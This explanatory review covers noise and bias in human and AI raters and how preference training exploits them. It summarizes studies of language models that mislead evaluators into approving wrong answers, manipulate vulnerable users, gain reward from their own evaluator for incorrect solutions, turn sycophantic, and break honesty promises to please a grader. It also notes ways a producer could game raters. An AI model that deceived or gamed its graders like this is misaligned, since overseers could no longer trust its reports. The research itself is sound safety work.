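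A rater's previous decision is a real example of a hidden influence on a verdict. *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) covers 150,357 decisions by 357 American asylum judges. Judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to reject an applicant if they had just approved the one before. Courts assign cases to judges at random, and judges take them in the order of filing, so the merits of neighbouring cases are unlikely to explain this. The analysis also adjusted for recent approval rates among other judges in the same court. The effect was stronger when the two cases were similar or close together in time, and among judges who approved about half of their cases.

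The same pattern appeared in two other professions. In an experiment in India, loan officers reviewed old applications in random order. Among officers with moderate approval rates whose pay did not strongly reward accuracy, the previous decision changed the outcome of up to 9% of decisions. Baseball umpires must call a pitch a strike if it passes through a defined zone. For pitches in the same location, they were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike if they had called the previous pitch a strike, and the effect more than doubled near the edge of the zone.

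Chen and colleagues think the most likely explanation is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of similar outcomes is due to end. They can't rule out a contrast effect, in which a case looks weaker because the one before it was strong. Quotas are a less likely explanation, because the most recent decision mattered even when the overall share of recent approvals was the same. Umpires also don't seem to have been compensating for doubtful calls, since the effect was at least as strong after obvious calls.

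A researcher who repeated an asylum file at random points in a judge's queue would record the influence of the previous decision as occasion noise and would find it hard to notice. If a judge approves a borderline case 48.35% of the time after an approval and 51.65% after a rejection, knowing the previous decision raises the accuracy of a prediction only from 50% to 51.65%. Someone who submits a batch of items and sets the order could still gain by putting a borderline item straight after one that is sure to fail. The benefit would be small, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether anyone had tried this.

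Such an influence can go in either direction. In the first card-game experiment, participants leaned slightly towards the deck that had been correct on the previous trial, while the judges, loan officers and umpires leaned away from their previous decision. A producer who relied on the wrong pattern would get worse verdicts.

A machine can learn patterns in a person's choices from that person's own behaviour. In 2020, Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan reported three experiments in which people played simple games against a computer. According to CSIRO (2021), the Australian science agency where Dezfouli worked, the system learned from participants' responses and used what it learned to steer them towards particular actions. Their choices were therefore partly predictable from the course of the game, which the computer partly controlled. These were laboratory games, so they do not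 show how well the same approach would work on someone who grades long written answers.

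## Can random inconsistency look like a bias?

A rater's random errors can look like a directional shift. This happens when researchers choose items based on the rater's first verdicts, when the scale leaves room for errors in only one direction, or when the analysis sorts noisy verdicts in a misleading way.

### Regression to the mean

Suppose a rater scores 1,000 answers and scores them all again a month later. Both times her scores average 60, with a standard deviation of 10, and the correlation between the two sets is 0.7, as it was for the software developers' repeated estimates. If the relationship is a straight line, the average second score is

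second score = 60 + 0.7 × (first score − 60)

Answers that first scored 80 will average 74 the second time, and answers that first scored 40 will average 46. With this correlation, lasting differences between answers account for 70% of the variance and occasion noise for 30%. An 80 is 20 points above the average. About 14 of those points reflect the rater's lasting opinion, and the other 6 are luck that doesn't repeat.

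Suppose a producer takes the 100 lowest-scoring answers, pads them and resubmits them. If the scores follow a bell curve, these answers averaged about 42 the first time and would average about 48 the second time even without padding. In a before-and-after comparison, padding would appear to raise scores by roughly five points. If the producer had padded the 100 highest-scoring answers instead, padding would appear to lower scores by five points.

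The rater has not become more moderate, since her scores are as spread out as before. The pattern also appears in reverse, with answers that got 80 on the second reading averaging 74 on the first.

Yes-or-no verdicts also show regression to the mean. When the fingerprint examiners were retested, seven in ten of their wrong exclusions did not recur. If a laboratory had run a training course before the retest and rechecked only the wrong exclusions, it might have credited the course with correcting them. It would also have missed the new errors that examiners made on other pairs.

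### The ends of the scale

Errors near the end of a scale have room on only one side, as Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) point out about confidence ratings in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*. Suppose a rater thinks an answer deserves 98 out of 100, but a random error adds or subtracts 10 points with equal probability. She can't give 108, so she gives either 88 or 100, and her scores average 94. An answer she thinks deserves 2 gets 12 or 0, averaging 6. An answer she thinks deserves 50 still averages 50.

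Unlike regression to the mean, this shift is in the rater's average verdict. More readings bring the average closer to 94, not 98, and choosing the items at random doesn't remove the shift.

### Overconfident and underconfident at once

Two findings about probability judgments once seemed to contradict each other. When psychologists grouped events by objective probability and averaged people's estimates, the estimates were too cautious. When they grouped the estimates by stated confidence and counted how often people were right, people seemed overconfident. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) reanalysed three studies and obtained both results from the same data by changing the method of analysis. It then reproduced both with a model that adds random error to people's true judgments.

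An invented example shows how this can happen. A forecaster judges 300 events, of which 100 have a 10% chance of happening, 100 have a 50% chance and 100 have a 90% chance. Her private judgment of each is exactly right. But the probability she states is 40 points too low a quarter of the time and 40 points too high a quarter of the time, except that she can't go below 0% or above 100%.

| Real chance | Says 0% | Says 10% | Says 50% | Says 90% | Says 100% | Average stated chance |
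|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25 | 50 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 17.5% |
| 50% | 0 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 0 | 50% |
| 90% | 0 | 0 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 82.5% |
| Share that happen | 10% | 23% | 50% | 77% | 90% | |

She looks underconfident in the rows, because she gives events with a 90% chance only 82.5% on average, but overconfident in the columns, because only 77% of the events she gives 90% happen. The ends of the scale cause the pattern in the rows. Regression to the mean causes the pattern in the columns, since her 90% forecasts include some events whose 50% chance she overstated.

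Checking a rater against an expert can mislead in the same way. If an auditor looks only at the answers the rater gave top marks, the expert will usually score them lower, even if the rater is no more generous than the expert.

Juslin and colleagues found similar problems in the hard–easy effect, the finding that people are overconfident about hard questions and underconfident about easy ones. Researchers measure overconfidence as average confidence minus the share of correct answers, and use the same share to measure difficulty. If a quiz happens to include many questions on which people's usual reasoning fails, the wrong answers make the quiz look harder and people look more overconfident. One remedy is to measure difficulty with half the questions and overconfidence with the other half.

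In 17 data sets from their own laboratory, Juslin and colleagues found that overconfidence fell by 0.63 percentage points for each extra point of accuracy. Correcting for the ends of the scale reduced this to 0.41, and also splitting the questions reduced it to 0.20, which was not reliably different from zero. They warn that each correction rests on assumptions and that combining corrections may let errors accumulate. In *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, Merkle similarly concludes from a mathematical analysis that judges of every type show the effect in almost all realistic situations, so finding it reveals little about how a particular judge thinks.

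The choice of questions mattered even more than these corrections. In 95 data sets whose questions were not a documented random sample, people were on average 73% confident and 64% correct. In 35 data sets with questions drawn at random from a defined population, such as all the countries in the world, they were again 73% confident but 72% correct. Some overconfidence remains when people instead give a range that they think contains the right number. Their ranges are too narrow, and Juslin and colleagues report that random error explains much of this but that a modest bias remains.

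### Can noise explain the classic biases?

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, make a bolder claim: people follow the rules of probability, and random error in doing so produces several classic biases. In their model, someone who estimates the chance of rain counts the rainy days in memory, but has a small probability d of misreading each day, taking a rainy one for dry or a dry one for rainy. If the true share of rainy days is p, the average estimate is

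p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = (1 − 2d)p + d

Suppose 90 of 100 remembered days were rainy and d is 10%. On average, the person recognises 81 of the rainy days and mistakes one dry day for rainy, which gives an estimate of 82%. A true share of 10% gives an estimate of 18%, and a true share of 50% gives 50%. Rainy and dry days are equally easy to misread, but when most days are rainy, the person mistakes more rainy days for dry ones than dry days for rainy ones. The estimates therefore move towards 50%, a bias that psychologists call conservatism.

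The model also explains why people's estimates for the parts of an event often add up to more than their estimate for the whole. Suppose three events each have a 20% chance and can't happen together. With d at 10%, the estimates average 26% each, or 78% in total, but the estimate for "any of the three" averages 58%. Each extra part adds another d to the total. When two events cover every possibility, such as rain and no rain, the errors cancel and the estimates add up to 100% on average, as experiments have found.

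People commit the conjunction fallacy when they rate a combination, such as "cloudy and cold", as more likely than "cold" alone. If nearly all cold days are cloudy, the two estimates have almost the same average, and random scatter will make the estimate for the combination higher nearly half the time. The simple model can't produce a rate above 50%. More than 80% of participants made the mistake in some of the original experiments by Kahneman and the psychologist Amos Tversky, but Costello and Watts cite more tightly controlled experiments with rates of 10% to 50%.

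To test the model, they looked for sums in which the errors should cancel. The laws of probability require that

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

Each estimate contains one d, and the sum adds two and subtracts two, so they cancel. When 83 people estimated the chances of different kinds of Irish weather, the sum averaged 0.66 on a 100-point scale, although they committed the conjunction fallacy in 49% of cases. In a second experiment, four other sums that should equal zero had one d left over, and they averaged between 22.5 and 26.5 points. Two sums with two d's left over averaged 48.7 and 52.7, about twice as much. It is hard to see why unrelated rules of thumb would produce this pattern.

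Other results are less convincing. In the second experiment, the original sum averaged −3.9 and a similar one averaged +3.8. Each is about three standard errors from zero if we treat the answers as independent, though Costello and Watts emphasise that the two together average almost exactly zero. They also found that people with a higher d committed more conjunction fallacies, with a correlation of 0.57, but they calculated d from the same estimates, so someone who rated "cloudy and cold" too highly would tend to score higher on both. Nobody in these two experiments answered the same question twice, so the researchers inferred the noise rather than measuring it.

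### A test with repeated judgments

A rival theory by Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater predicts the same averages. In their account, people recall or imagine a few instances, read them correctly, and then move the resulting proportion towards the middle because a small sample is unreliable. If S of N instances fit the description, the estimate is

(S + b) / (N + 2b)

where b sets the strength of the adjustment. Someone who draws one ball from an urn and sees that it is red would estimate, with b equal to 1, that two-thirds of the balls are red. The average estimate is again (1 − 2d)p + d, but d now equals b / (N + 2b). Eight instances and a b of 1 make d 10%, so a true share of 90% again becomes 82%. The pull towards the middle is no longer a product of noise. It is a systematic correction for it.

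Sundh, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*, realised that the theories differ in how much repeated estimates should vary. For an event that happened in none of eight remembered instances, with a d of 10%, both theories predict an average estimate of 10%. If people misread their memories, their estimates will vary around that average with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. If they correctly count zero instances and then adjust, they will say 10% every time.

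For events in general, the researchers fitted this line:

variance = α + β × average estimate × (1 − average estimate)

Both theories predict a positive β, so estimates near 50% should vary most. The misreading theory predicts that α is zero, and the adjustment theory predicts that it is negative. Ordinary noise added to a fixed answer would make α positive and β close to zero.

They applied this to four experiments, two of which Zhu, Sanborn and Chater had already published. In total, 323 people answered each question three times. Most questions were about English weather, but one experiment asked about future events such as an early general election. In all four experiments β was positive and α was negative, as the adjustment theory predicts. People seemed to use only about three to seven instances per estimate, and d was between 4% and 8%.

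The original model by Costello and Watts fails this test because it assumes people go through all their memories, and so predicts the same variance for every event. A version with small samples correctly predicts that estimates near 50% vary most, but it doesn't predict the negative α. Sanborn and colleagues also say that ordinary noise cut off at the ends of the scale doesn't explain the results, because it would make the variance too even across the scale.

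The results don't rule out that people sometimes misread their memories, since misreading could occur alongside the adjustment without changing the fitted line. The evidence is stronger for groups than for individuals, as α was significantly negative for only 76 of the 323 people. Sundh and colleagues expected this with so few repeats per person. They also acknowledge that at least one other kind of model can produce a negative α with suitable settings.

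Theories of limited mental resources also don't all predict a pull towards the middle. In *Biases and Variability from Costly Bayesian Inference*, Prat-Carrabin, Meyniel and colleagues (2021) show mathematically that if precise beliefs take effort, people will gradually forget old evidence, and their estimates will fluctuate and overstate small probabilities on average. If it takes effort to believe that the world is unpredictable, they will understate small probabilities instead.

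### Which shifts survive an audit?

Two precautions remove many of the false patterns: choosing items without regard to their first verdicts, and comparing changed items with identical repeats.

| Apparent shift | Items chosen independently of the first verdict | Comparison with identical repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with low first scores do better the second time | Disappears | Disappears |
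| Excellent answers score too low and terrible ones too high | Remains | Usually disappears |
| Padding raises scores | Remains | Remains |

For example, if the rater scored the 100 worst answers again unchanged, their scores would also rise by about five points, so only a larger rise would be evidence that padding works.

The comparison can still find a shift that comes from noise if the change makes the item harder to judge. Suppose scores are capped at 0 and 100, and the rater's random error is 2 points either way for plain answers and 10 points either way for padded ones. An answer that deserves 98 averages 98 when plain and 94 when padded, while one that deserves 2 averages 2 when plain and 6 when padded. The producer of a terrible answer can therefore gain four points on average by padding it, which makes this an exploitable bias even though the rater's errors have no direction.

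Producers can use other effects of noise too. If only the latest verdict counts, someone who resubmits every rejected answer unchanged benefits from regression to the mean. An insurance seller who lists three separate 20% risks, instead of one combined risk of 60%, could raise a customer's total estimate from 58% to 78% if d is 10%. The seller doesn't need to know whether misread memories or a correction for small samples causes the increase, because both theories predict the same averages.

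## What do averaging and optimization do to each kind of error?

Averaging several verdicts reduces noise but does nothing to a bias they all share. If the noise in one verdict has variance σ², the noise in the average of k independent verdicts has variance σ²/k. Take the rater who scored an essay on different days, with a bias of 6 points and a noise variance of 8:

| Verdicts averaged | Bias² | Noise variance | Mean squared error |
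|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 8 | 44 |
| 2 | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| 8 | 36 | 1 | 37 |
| 80 | 36 | 0.1 | 36.1 |

The first few extra verdicts do most of the good, and no number of them gets the error below 36.

Averaging also removes more noise when the verdicts come from different raters. Suppose the variance components are 0.5 for level noise, 0.8 for stable pattern noise and 0.7 for occasion noise, or 2.0 in total. Asking one rater ten times divides only the occasion noise by ten, which leaves 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.07 = 1.37. Asking ten raters once each divides all three components by ten and leaves 0.20. But if all ten raters favor padded answers, their average will be as biased as a single verdict.

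### Errors that raters share

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that strain pushes raters towards emotionally validating answers, and they use a simple model to show why more data would not remove this bias. Suppose a fifth of the labels come from strained raters, and strain raises the probability that they choose a certain kind of answer by 0.15. Across all the labels, the probability rises by 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03, for example from 50% to 53%. Collecting a million labels would make the estimate of 53% very precise, but would not bring it closer to 50%.

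They make a separate point about raters whose errors are correlated, perhaps because they work for the same company under the same conditions. If raters work in groups of n, and the correlation between two raters in a group is ρ, the number of labels is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. The reduction factor is

1 + (n − 1)ρ

With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 20.9, so 1,000 raters giving one label each give about as much information as 48 independent raters. For a percentage near 50, that widens the margin of error from about 3 points to about 14. The correlation doesn't change the 0.03 shift in this model, but it makes the shift much harder to detect.

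These values are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that nobody has directly measured the correlation among people who label preferences for AI training.

### Choosing the best-rated item

Random noise can still do harm when someone selects items by their verdicts. Suppose 16 answers differ in quality with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the rater's noise also has a standard deviation of 10. The scores then have a standard deviation of √200, or 14.1. The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning answer scores about 25 points above average. Quality and noise contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so about half of that lead, 12.5 points, is luck. A fresh verdict on the winner will on average be lower by that amount.

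Now suppose the answers also differ in how much they flatter the reader, and that flattery earns undeserved points, again with a standard deviation of 10. The winner's average lead divides up as follows:

| Verdicts averaged before choosing | Lead due to quality | Lead due to flattery | Lead due to luck | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 30.6 |
| 4 | 11.8 | 11.8 | 2.9 | 26.5 |
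| Unlimited | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 | 25.0 |

Fresh verdicts would remove the luck from the scores in any row, but not the points gained by flattery. Averaging verdicts before choosing an answer leads to one that is better but also more flattering. Noise hides differences between answers, whether they come from quality or bias, so reducing it helps an optimizer find both kinds.

### Submitting again and again

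A producer can also exploit noise by resubmitting the same item. If raters approve it 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of 20 independent submissions is approved is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Requiring two independent approvals for each submission would reduce the chance to 1% per submission and 18% over all 20.

The calculation depends on where the 10% comes from. If one rater in ten always approves the item and the others never do, sending it back to the same rater never changes the verdict, but sending it to 20 randomly chosen raters again gives an 88% chance of at least one approval.

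An optimizer that keeps only the highest scores will also favour the items that raters score most noisily. Suppose eight clear answers and eight vague ones all deserve 60 points, and a rater's noise has a standard deviation of 5 for the clear answers and 15 for the vague ones. The best-rated clear answer will score about 67 on average, and the best-rated vague one about 81. The winner will usually be vague, even though vague answers don't score higher on average. A producer who studies the winners to learn what raters like will then learn to write vaguely.

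An optimizer that aims at the average score gains nothing from this kind of noise. Reinforcement learning aims at the average, so if raters gave fresh verdicts throughout training, their noise would slow the learning without pulling it in a particular direction. But developers usually collect one batch of labels, train a reward model on it and then optimize against that model. If the raters happened to favour some odd phrase in that batch, the reward model may give the phrase extra points every time, turning noise in the labels into a fixed error that an optimizer can exploit.

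### How much error can a learner tolerate?

How much labelling error a learning algorithm can tolerate depends heavily on the kind of error. *Learning from Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) considers labels that chance flips with a fixed probability η, regardless of the item. It shows that a learner can still find a rule as accurate as desired, provided that η is below 50% and there are enough examples. At an η of 40%, an item that deserves a "yes" gets one 60% of the time, so the correct label is still the more common one. But an item that deserves a "no" now gets a "yes" 40% of the time. The gap between these two rates is 1 − 2η, and the paper's upper bound on the number of examples needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η)². Compared with error-free labels, the bound is 4 times as large when 25% of labels are flipped and 25 times as large when 40% are.

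*Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (Kearns and Li, 1993) considers an adversary who controls a share of the examples and can choose both the items and their labels. No method can guarantee learning a rule that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of items once the adversary's share reaches ε/(1 + ε), which is about 4.8% when ε is 5%.

Suppose two possible rules disagree about 5% of items, and the learner gets 1,000 honest examples and 50 from the adversary. About 50 of the honest examples concern the disputed items. The adversary's examples give the same items the opposite labels, so the evidence is evenly split between the two rules. Collecting more data in the same proportions would leave it evenly split.

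The reassuring result about random flips does not cover biased raters, even though they are not adversaries, because their errors depend on the item. A producer who knows the raters' weaknesses has part of the adversary's power, because the producer chooses the items but not the labels.

Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, found a similar contrast in simulations of language data. Machine learning tolerated quite unreliable labels if annotators' disagreements looked like random noise. If the disagreements followed a pattern, as when one annotator overuses a label, the algorithm learned that pattern along with the real ones. The test labels can contain the same pattern, which makes the algorithm look more accurate than it is. Even agreement of 0.8 on a measure such as kappa did not rule this out.

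Preference labels seem to fall between these cases. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang et al., 2026) points out that raters judge an answer consistently if it ignores a clear instruction, but less consistently if it trades practical help for empathy. Error rates therefore vary from item to item, and researchers generally can't work them out from the labels alone. For example, if 60% of raters approve an answer, perhaps 60% prefer it and nobody made a mistake, or perhaps 50% prefer it and a fifth of the others approved it by mistake (50% + 0.2 × 50% = 60%).

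Pan and colleagues use a small set of trusted labels to estimate the error rates of the rest. They suggest getting the trusted labels from experts or by having raters label the same items repeatedly. Repeated labeling works only when the errors don't share a direction, since a thousand raters with the same bias will agree on the wrong label.

The usual formula for preferences has one parameter for how consistently raters choose what they really prefer, and it treats every departure as random. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) let this parameter vary. They built training sets in which three-quarters of the labels favoured an answer reflecting a known bias, such as the conjunction fallacy. A language model estimated how likely each choice was to be biased, and training gave suspect choices less weight. The resulting models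 chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained in the usual way. But the method still needed a standard from outside the biased labels, since the researchers knew which answers were correct and used 20 annotated examples of each bias to calibrate the bias estimates.

### Training on variable and consistent raters

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, tested what the raters' variability does to training. They trained language models on preferences from three sources:

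| Source of preferences | How often one verdict differed from the majority of three |
|---|---|
| Paid human raters | 35% |
| 13 simulated raters, with 25% of verdicts flipped at random | 43% |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 10% |

The simulated raters were language models with varied instructions. For each source of ratings, the researchers optimized models against the resulting reward model to different degrees, then measured how often raters preferred the optimized models' answers to those of an older OpenAI model. This win rate rose and then fell as optimization continued with the human and the simulated raters, but it did not fall with the single GPT-4 prompt.

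The decline was strongest when the simulation had both several raters and random flips, but it also seemed to occur with the flips alone. This fits the idea that random errors in the labels become fixed errors in the reward model. These errors should shrink with more labels, but a bias that raters share should not.

The steady rise under GPT-4 is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-4 supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts. If the models had learned to exploit GPT-4's preferences, their win rate would also have risen. Human verdicts are a better test. People preferred the answers of the model trained on GPT-4's labels 50% of the time, compared with 43% for the one trained on the noisy simulated labels, 44% for the model before this training and 55% for one trained on human labels. In this one comparison, then, less noisy labels produced a model that people liked better.

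The models learned, in part, to write longer answers. Choosing the best of 16 answers by reward raised the average length from 278 characters to 570, and both the people and the simulated raters preferred longer answers. The win rates don't show how much of the extra length was useful.

### Do models learn to win approval for wrong answers?

To find out whether training exploits raters, researchers need questions with known answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration with two tasks. In one, a model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a computer program. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question answering had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students who knew how to program had ten minutes to judge each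 program. Both groups earned more for judging correctly.

For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models. They trained one on earlier human judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, in imitation of how the students checked them. Training barely improved correctness, but it raised approval:

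| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Evaluators did not know which version they were judging and never saw the same question twice. They spent at least as long on the later answers.

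If training had only made wrong answers harder to judge, evaluators might have guessed and approved about half of them. The programming result is consistent with this, but the approval rates of 65% and 70% on the reading task are too high for guessing. Evaluators might also approve most answers when in doubt, but they gave full confidence to more of the wrong answers after the model was trained, which suggests that the answers had persuaded them. Wen and colleagues found that the trained model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. Its faulty programs often passed every test that the evaluators wrote.

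In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that major bugs in the original study made its training unrealistic and easy to exploit, and may account for much of its result. They corrected the problems in one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claim, though they say their own evidence is not comprehensive. The original study's evaluators may have been more easily fooled by the answers they saw, but the study is now weak evidence that standard training on paid raters' verdicts produces such answers.

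Training on the reactions of a model's users may be riskier, because users differ in how easily a model can manipulate them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained models to win approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. An audit of average verdicts could easily miss this. If manipulation raised vulnerable users' ratings by 40 points and left the rest unchanged, the average would rise by only 0.8 points. However, vulnerable users may be easier to identify in a simulation than in real life.

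Preference training can increase both approval and misleading language. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), it raised the share of answers with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%. In a simulated marketplace, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). The evaluators may have liked something else in the answers, so the joint rise doesn't prove that they rewarded these habits.

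The evidence of exploitation is clearer when reward and accuracy move in opposite directions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned to solve reasoning problems while acting as its own evaluator, and its reward depended on its answers to questions about its own solutions. Accuracy improved at first. With much longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell sharply, because the model had learned to get a "yes" from the evaluator for incorrect solutions. Its written reasoning had become formulaic and had little to do with the problem. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 1% of the problems prevented the collapse.

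### How training enlarges a small preference

The mathematics of preference training shows how a slight bias in the labels can have a large effect on a model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse training that maximizes reward while penalizing departures from the original model. At the ideal solution, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

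old probability × e^(βr)

where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of optimization. If answers with some feature all earn g more points than answers without it, training multiplies the odds of producing the feature by e^(βg).

Take Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's shift from 50% to 53%. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a 53% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of log(0.53/0.47), or 0.12 points. The effect on the trained model depends on β and on how common the feature was to begin with:

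| Strength of optimization (β) | Feature starts at 50% | Feature starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 77% | 3.2% |
| 30 | 97% | 27% |

The raters' preference is equally slight in every row. A developer who checked the labels might think it too small to matter.

A feature's average reward can't always be used to predict whether training will make the feature more or less common. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original model is equally likely to correct it or agree. Corrections always get a reward of 1. Nine in ten agreeing answers get 0, but the tenth is so charming that it gets 5, so agreement averages only 0.5. With a β of 0.1, training reduces agreement slightly, from 50% to 49%. With a β of 1, it raises agreement to 85%, because e^(βr) gives far more weight to the few charming answers. An auditor who compared average rewards, or tried only weak optimization,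 would have predicted that agreement would fall. Shapira and colleagues prove that this kind of reversal can occur in general, and that choosing the highest-rewarded of N answers also favours whatever is common among the top scores.

They then examined public reward models. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a reply, and for each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that did not. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers earned a higher average reward. Choosing the highest-reward answer from several increased agreement with the mistake on those questions and reduced it on the others. A reward model could therefore appear to favour the truth when its results are averaged over all the questions, even though optimization makes the answers to about a third of them worse.

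Shapira and colleagues trace the preference for agreement to the labels, but they do not know why raters would have it. Raters may find agreement kinder, or they may share the user's mistake. If they share the mistake, bias should be worse when the person who wrote the question also judges the answers, but Shapira and colleagues have not tested this.

### A feature that raters do not like

A feature can become more common in training even if raters have no preference for it. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a model so that, on certain prompts, its better answers tended to contain the word "AI" and its worse ones did not. They then had GPT-4.1 rank the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness, and trained a reward model on the rankings.

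The raters chose the good answers, which tended to contain the word "AI". Further training raised the share of answers containing it from 19% to 100%, while choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers raised it from 20% to 60%. In pairs of answers that were similar apart from the word, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without it in 79% of cases, but the reward model gave the one with it a higher score in 77%. When the researchers made answers with and without the word similar in quality, it no longer became more common.

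An audit of the rater would have found no bias towards the word, since GPT-4.1 mildly disliked it. The error arose because a label records which answer won but not why. To find such errors, researchers have to run the same controlled comparison on the reward model as on the rater. If a trained model starts to use a feature more, that alone does not show that its raters were biased towards the feature.

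### Why ordinary items can hide the problem

Developers often correct a known bias in a reward model and then check the model on a standard set of answers. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution* that this check can fail to predict the outcome of training, because the outcome depends on which language model the developer trains and scores on a fixed set of answers do not. They construct four starting models for which a corrected reward model has identical scores on the standard set. Training removes the bias in the first case, removes it with side effects in the second, moves it to a different feature in the third and overcorrects in the fourth. No score from the standard set can distinguish these cases, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer in it.

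They also produced such a failure in practice. During reinforcement learning of a small Llama model, they subtracted points for length, with these results for the strongest penalty:

| Measure | No penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. Training without the length penalty left both confidence and factual accuracy unchanged, so the penalty was responsible for the changes in both. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the model could no longer earn reward through length, so it earned reward by sounding confident instead. A length penalty also discourages hedging, because hedges add length. This explains the higher confidence more directly than the lower factual accuracy, which may have fallen partly because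 the model had less room to work out an answer.

A published length correction failed in a different way. Across a standard set of answers, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. But optimization compares answers to the same question, and within questions, four of the five reward models ended up favouring shorter answers. In three of them, the link with length was stronger than before the correction.

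To check whether a correction has removed a bias or only moved it to another feature, researchers can optimize a model against the corrected reward, then measure the true quality of its answers and look for other features that have changed. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough to show that a bias had been removed rather than moved. Their proposed test can still miss a bias that moves to a feature nobody is measuring.

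### Models that aim at the grader

A language model can find a rater's weaknesses by trial and error. It may also learn to work out what the rater will reward and do that, which researchers call reward-seeking. This is hard to detect because, whenever the rater rewards the behaviour developers intend, a reward-seeking model will act the same way as a model that does what they intend.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that had no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents that described the grader as rewarding finished tasks while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Both copies then had to choose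 between keeping a promise of honesty and breaking it to finish a coding task:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finished tasks | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. On 14 coding evaluations, later versions also sided more with the grader on matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use, although the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents described a conflict between users and developers, with no grader involved, the models' behaviour changed comparatively little over training. In a separate comparison, a model trained to cheat on tests was more than twice as sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences as the same model without that training.

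The experiment shows that a model can change its behaviour to suit a grader without first trying answers and seeing how they score. It planted false beliefs in models without safety training, so it does not show how often released models do this. A model that does can exploit a rater's bias as soon as it learns of the bias, whether from experience or from a document. If the model is mistaken about what the rater likes, its answers will shift in a consistent direction that the rater does not reward.

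## Are consistent language-model judges less biased?

Researchers can give a language-model judge the same item 50 times at little cost. If each request starts a new conversation, the judge has no memory of its earlier verdicts and doesn't tire, so its repeated verdicts show occasion noise more cleanly than a person's do. In one large comparison of such judges, the two that repeated their verdicts most reliably also had the strongest bias towards one position.

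### Repeatability and position bias

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models from nine companies as judges and collected about 541,000 judgments. Their results on position bias come from MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons between two answers. They showed judges each pair in both orders and repeated identical requests three to five times for 17 of the judges.

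Their test–retest reliability measures how much a judge agrees with itself on identical repeats. They label it Krippendorff's alpha, but their other figures suggest that it is the share of repeats that agree. A reliability of 0.992 would then mean that two identical runs disagree on 0.8% of items. They measure position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of comparisons won by the first answer. A judge without position bias scores zero, because each answer comes first half the time.

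| Judge | Verdicts that change on an identical repeat | Verdicts that change when the answers swap places | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.8% | 18.9% | 0.192 |
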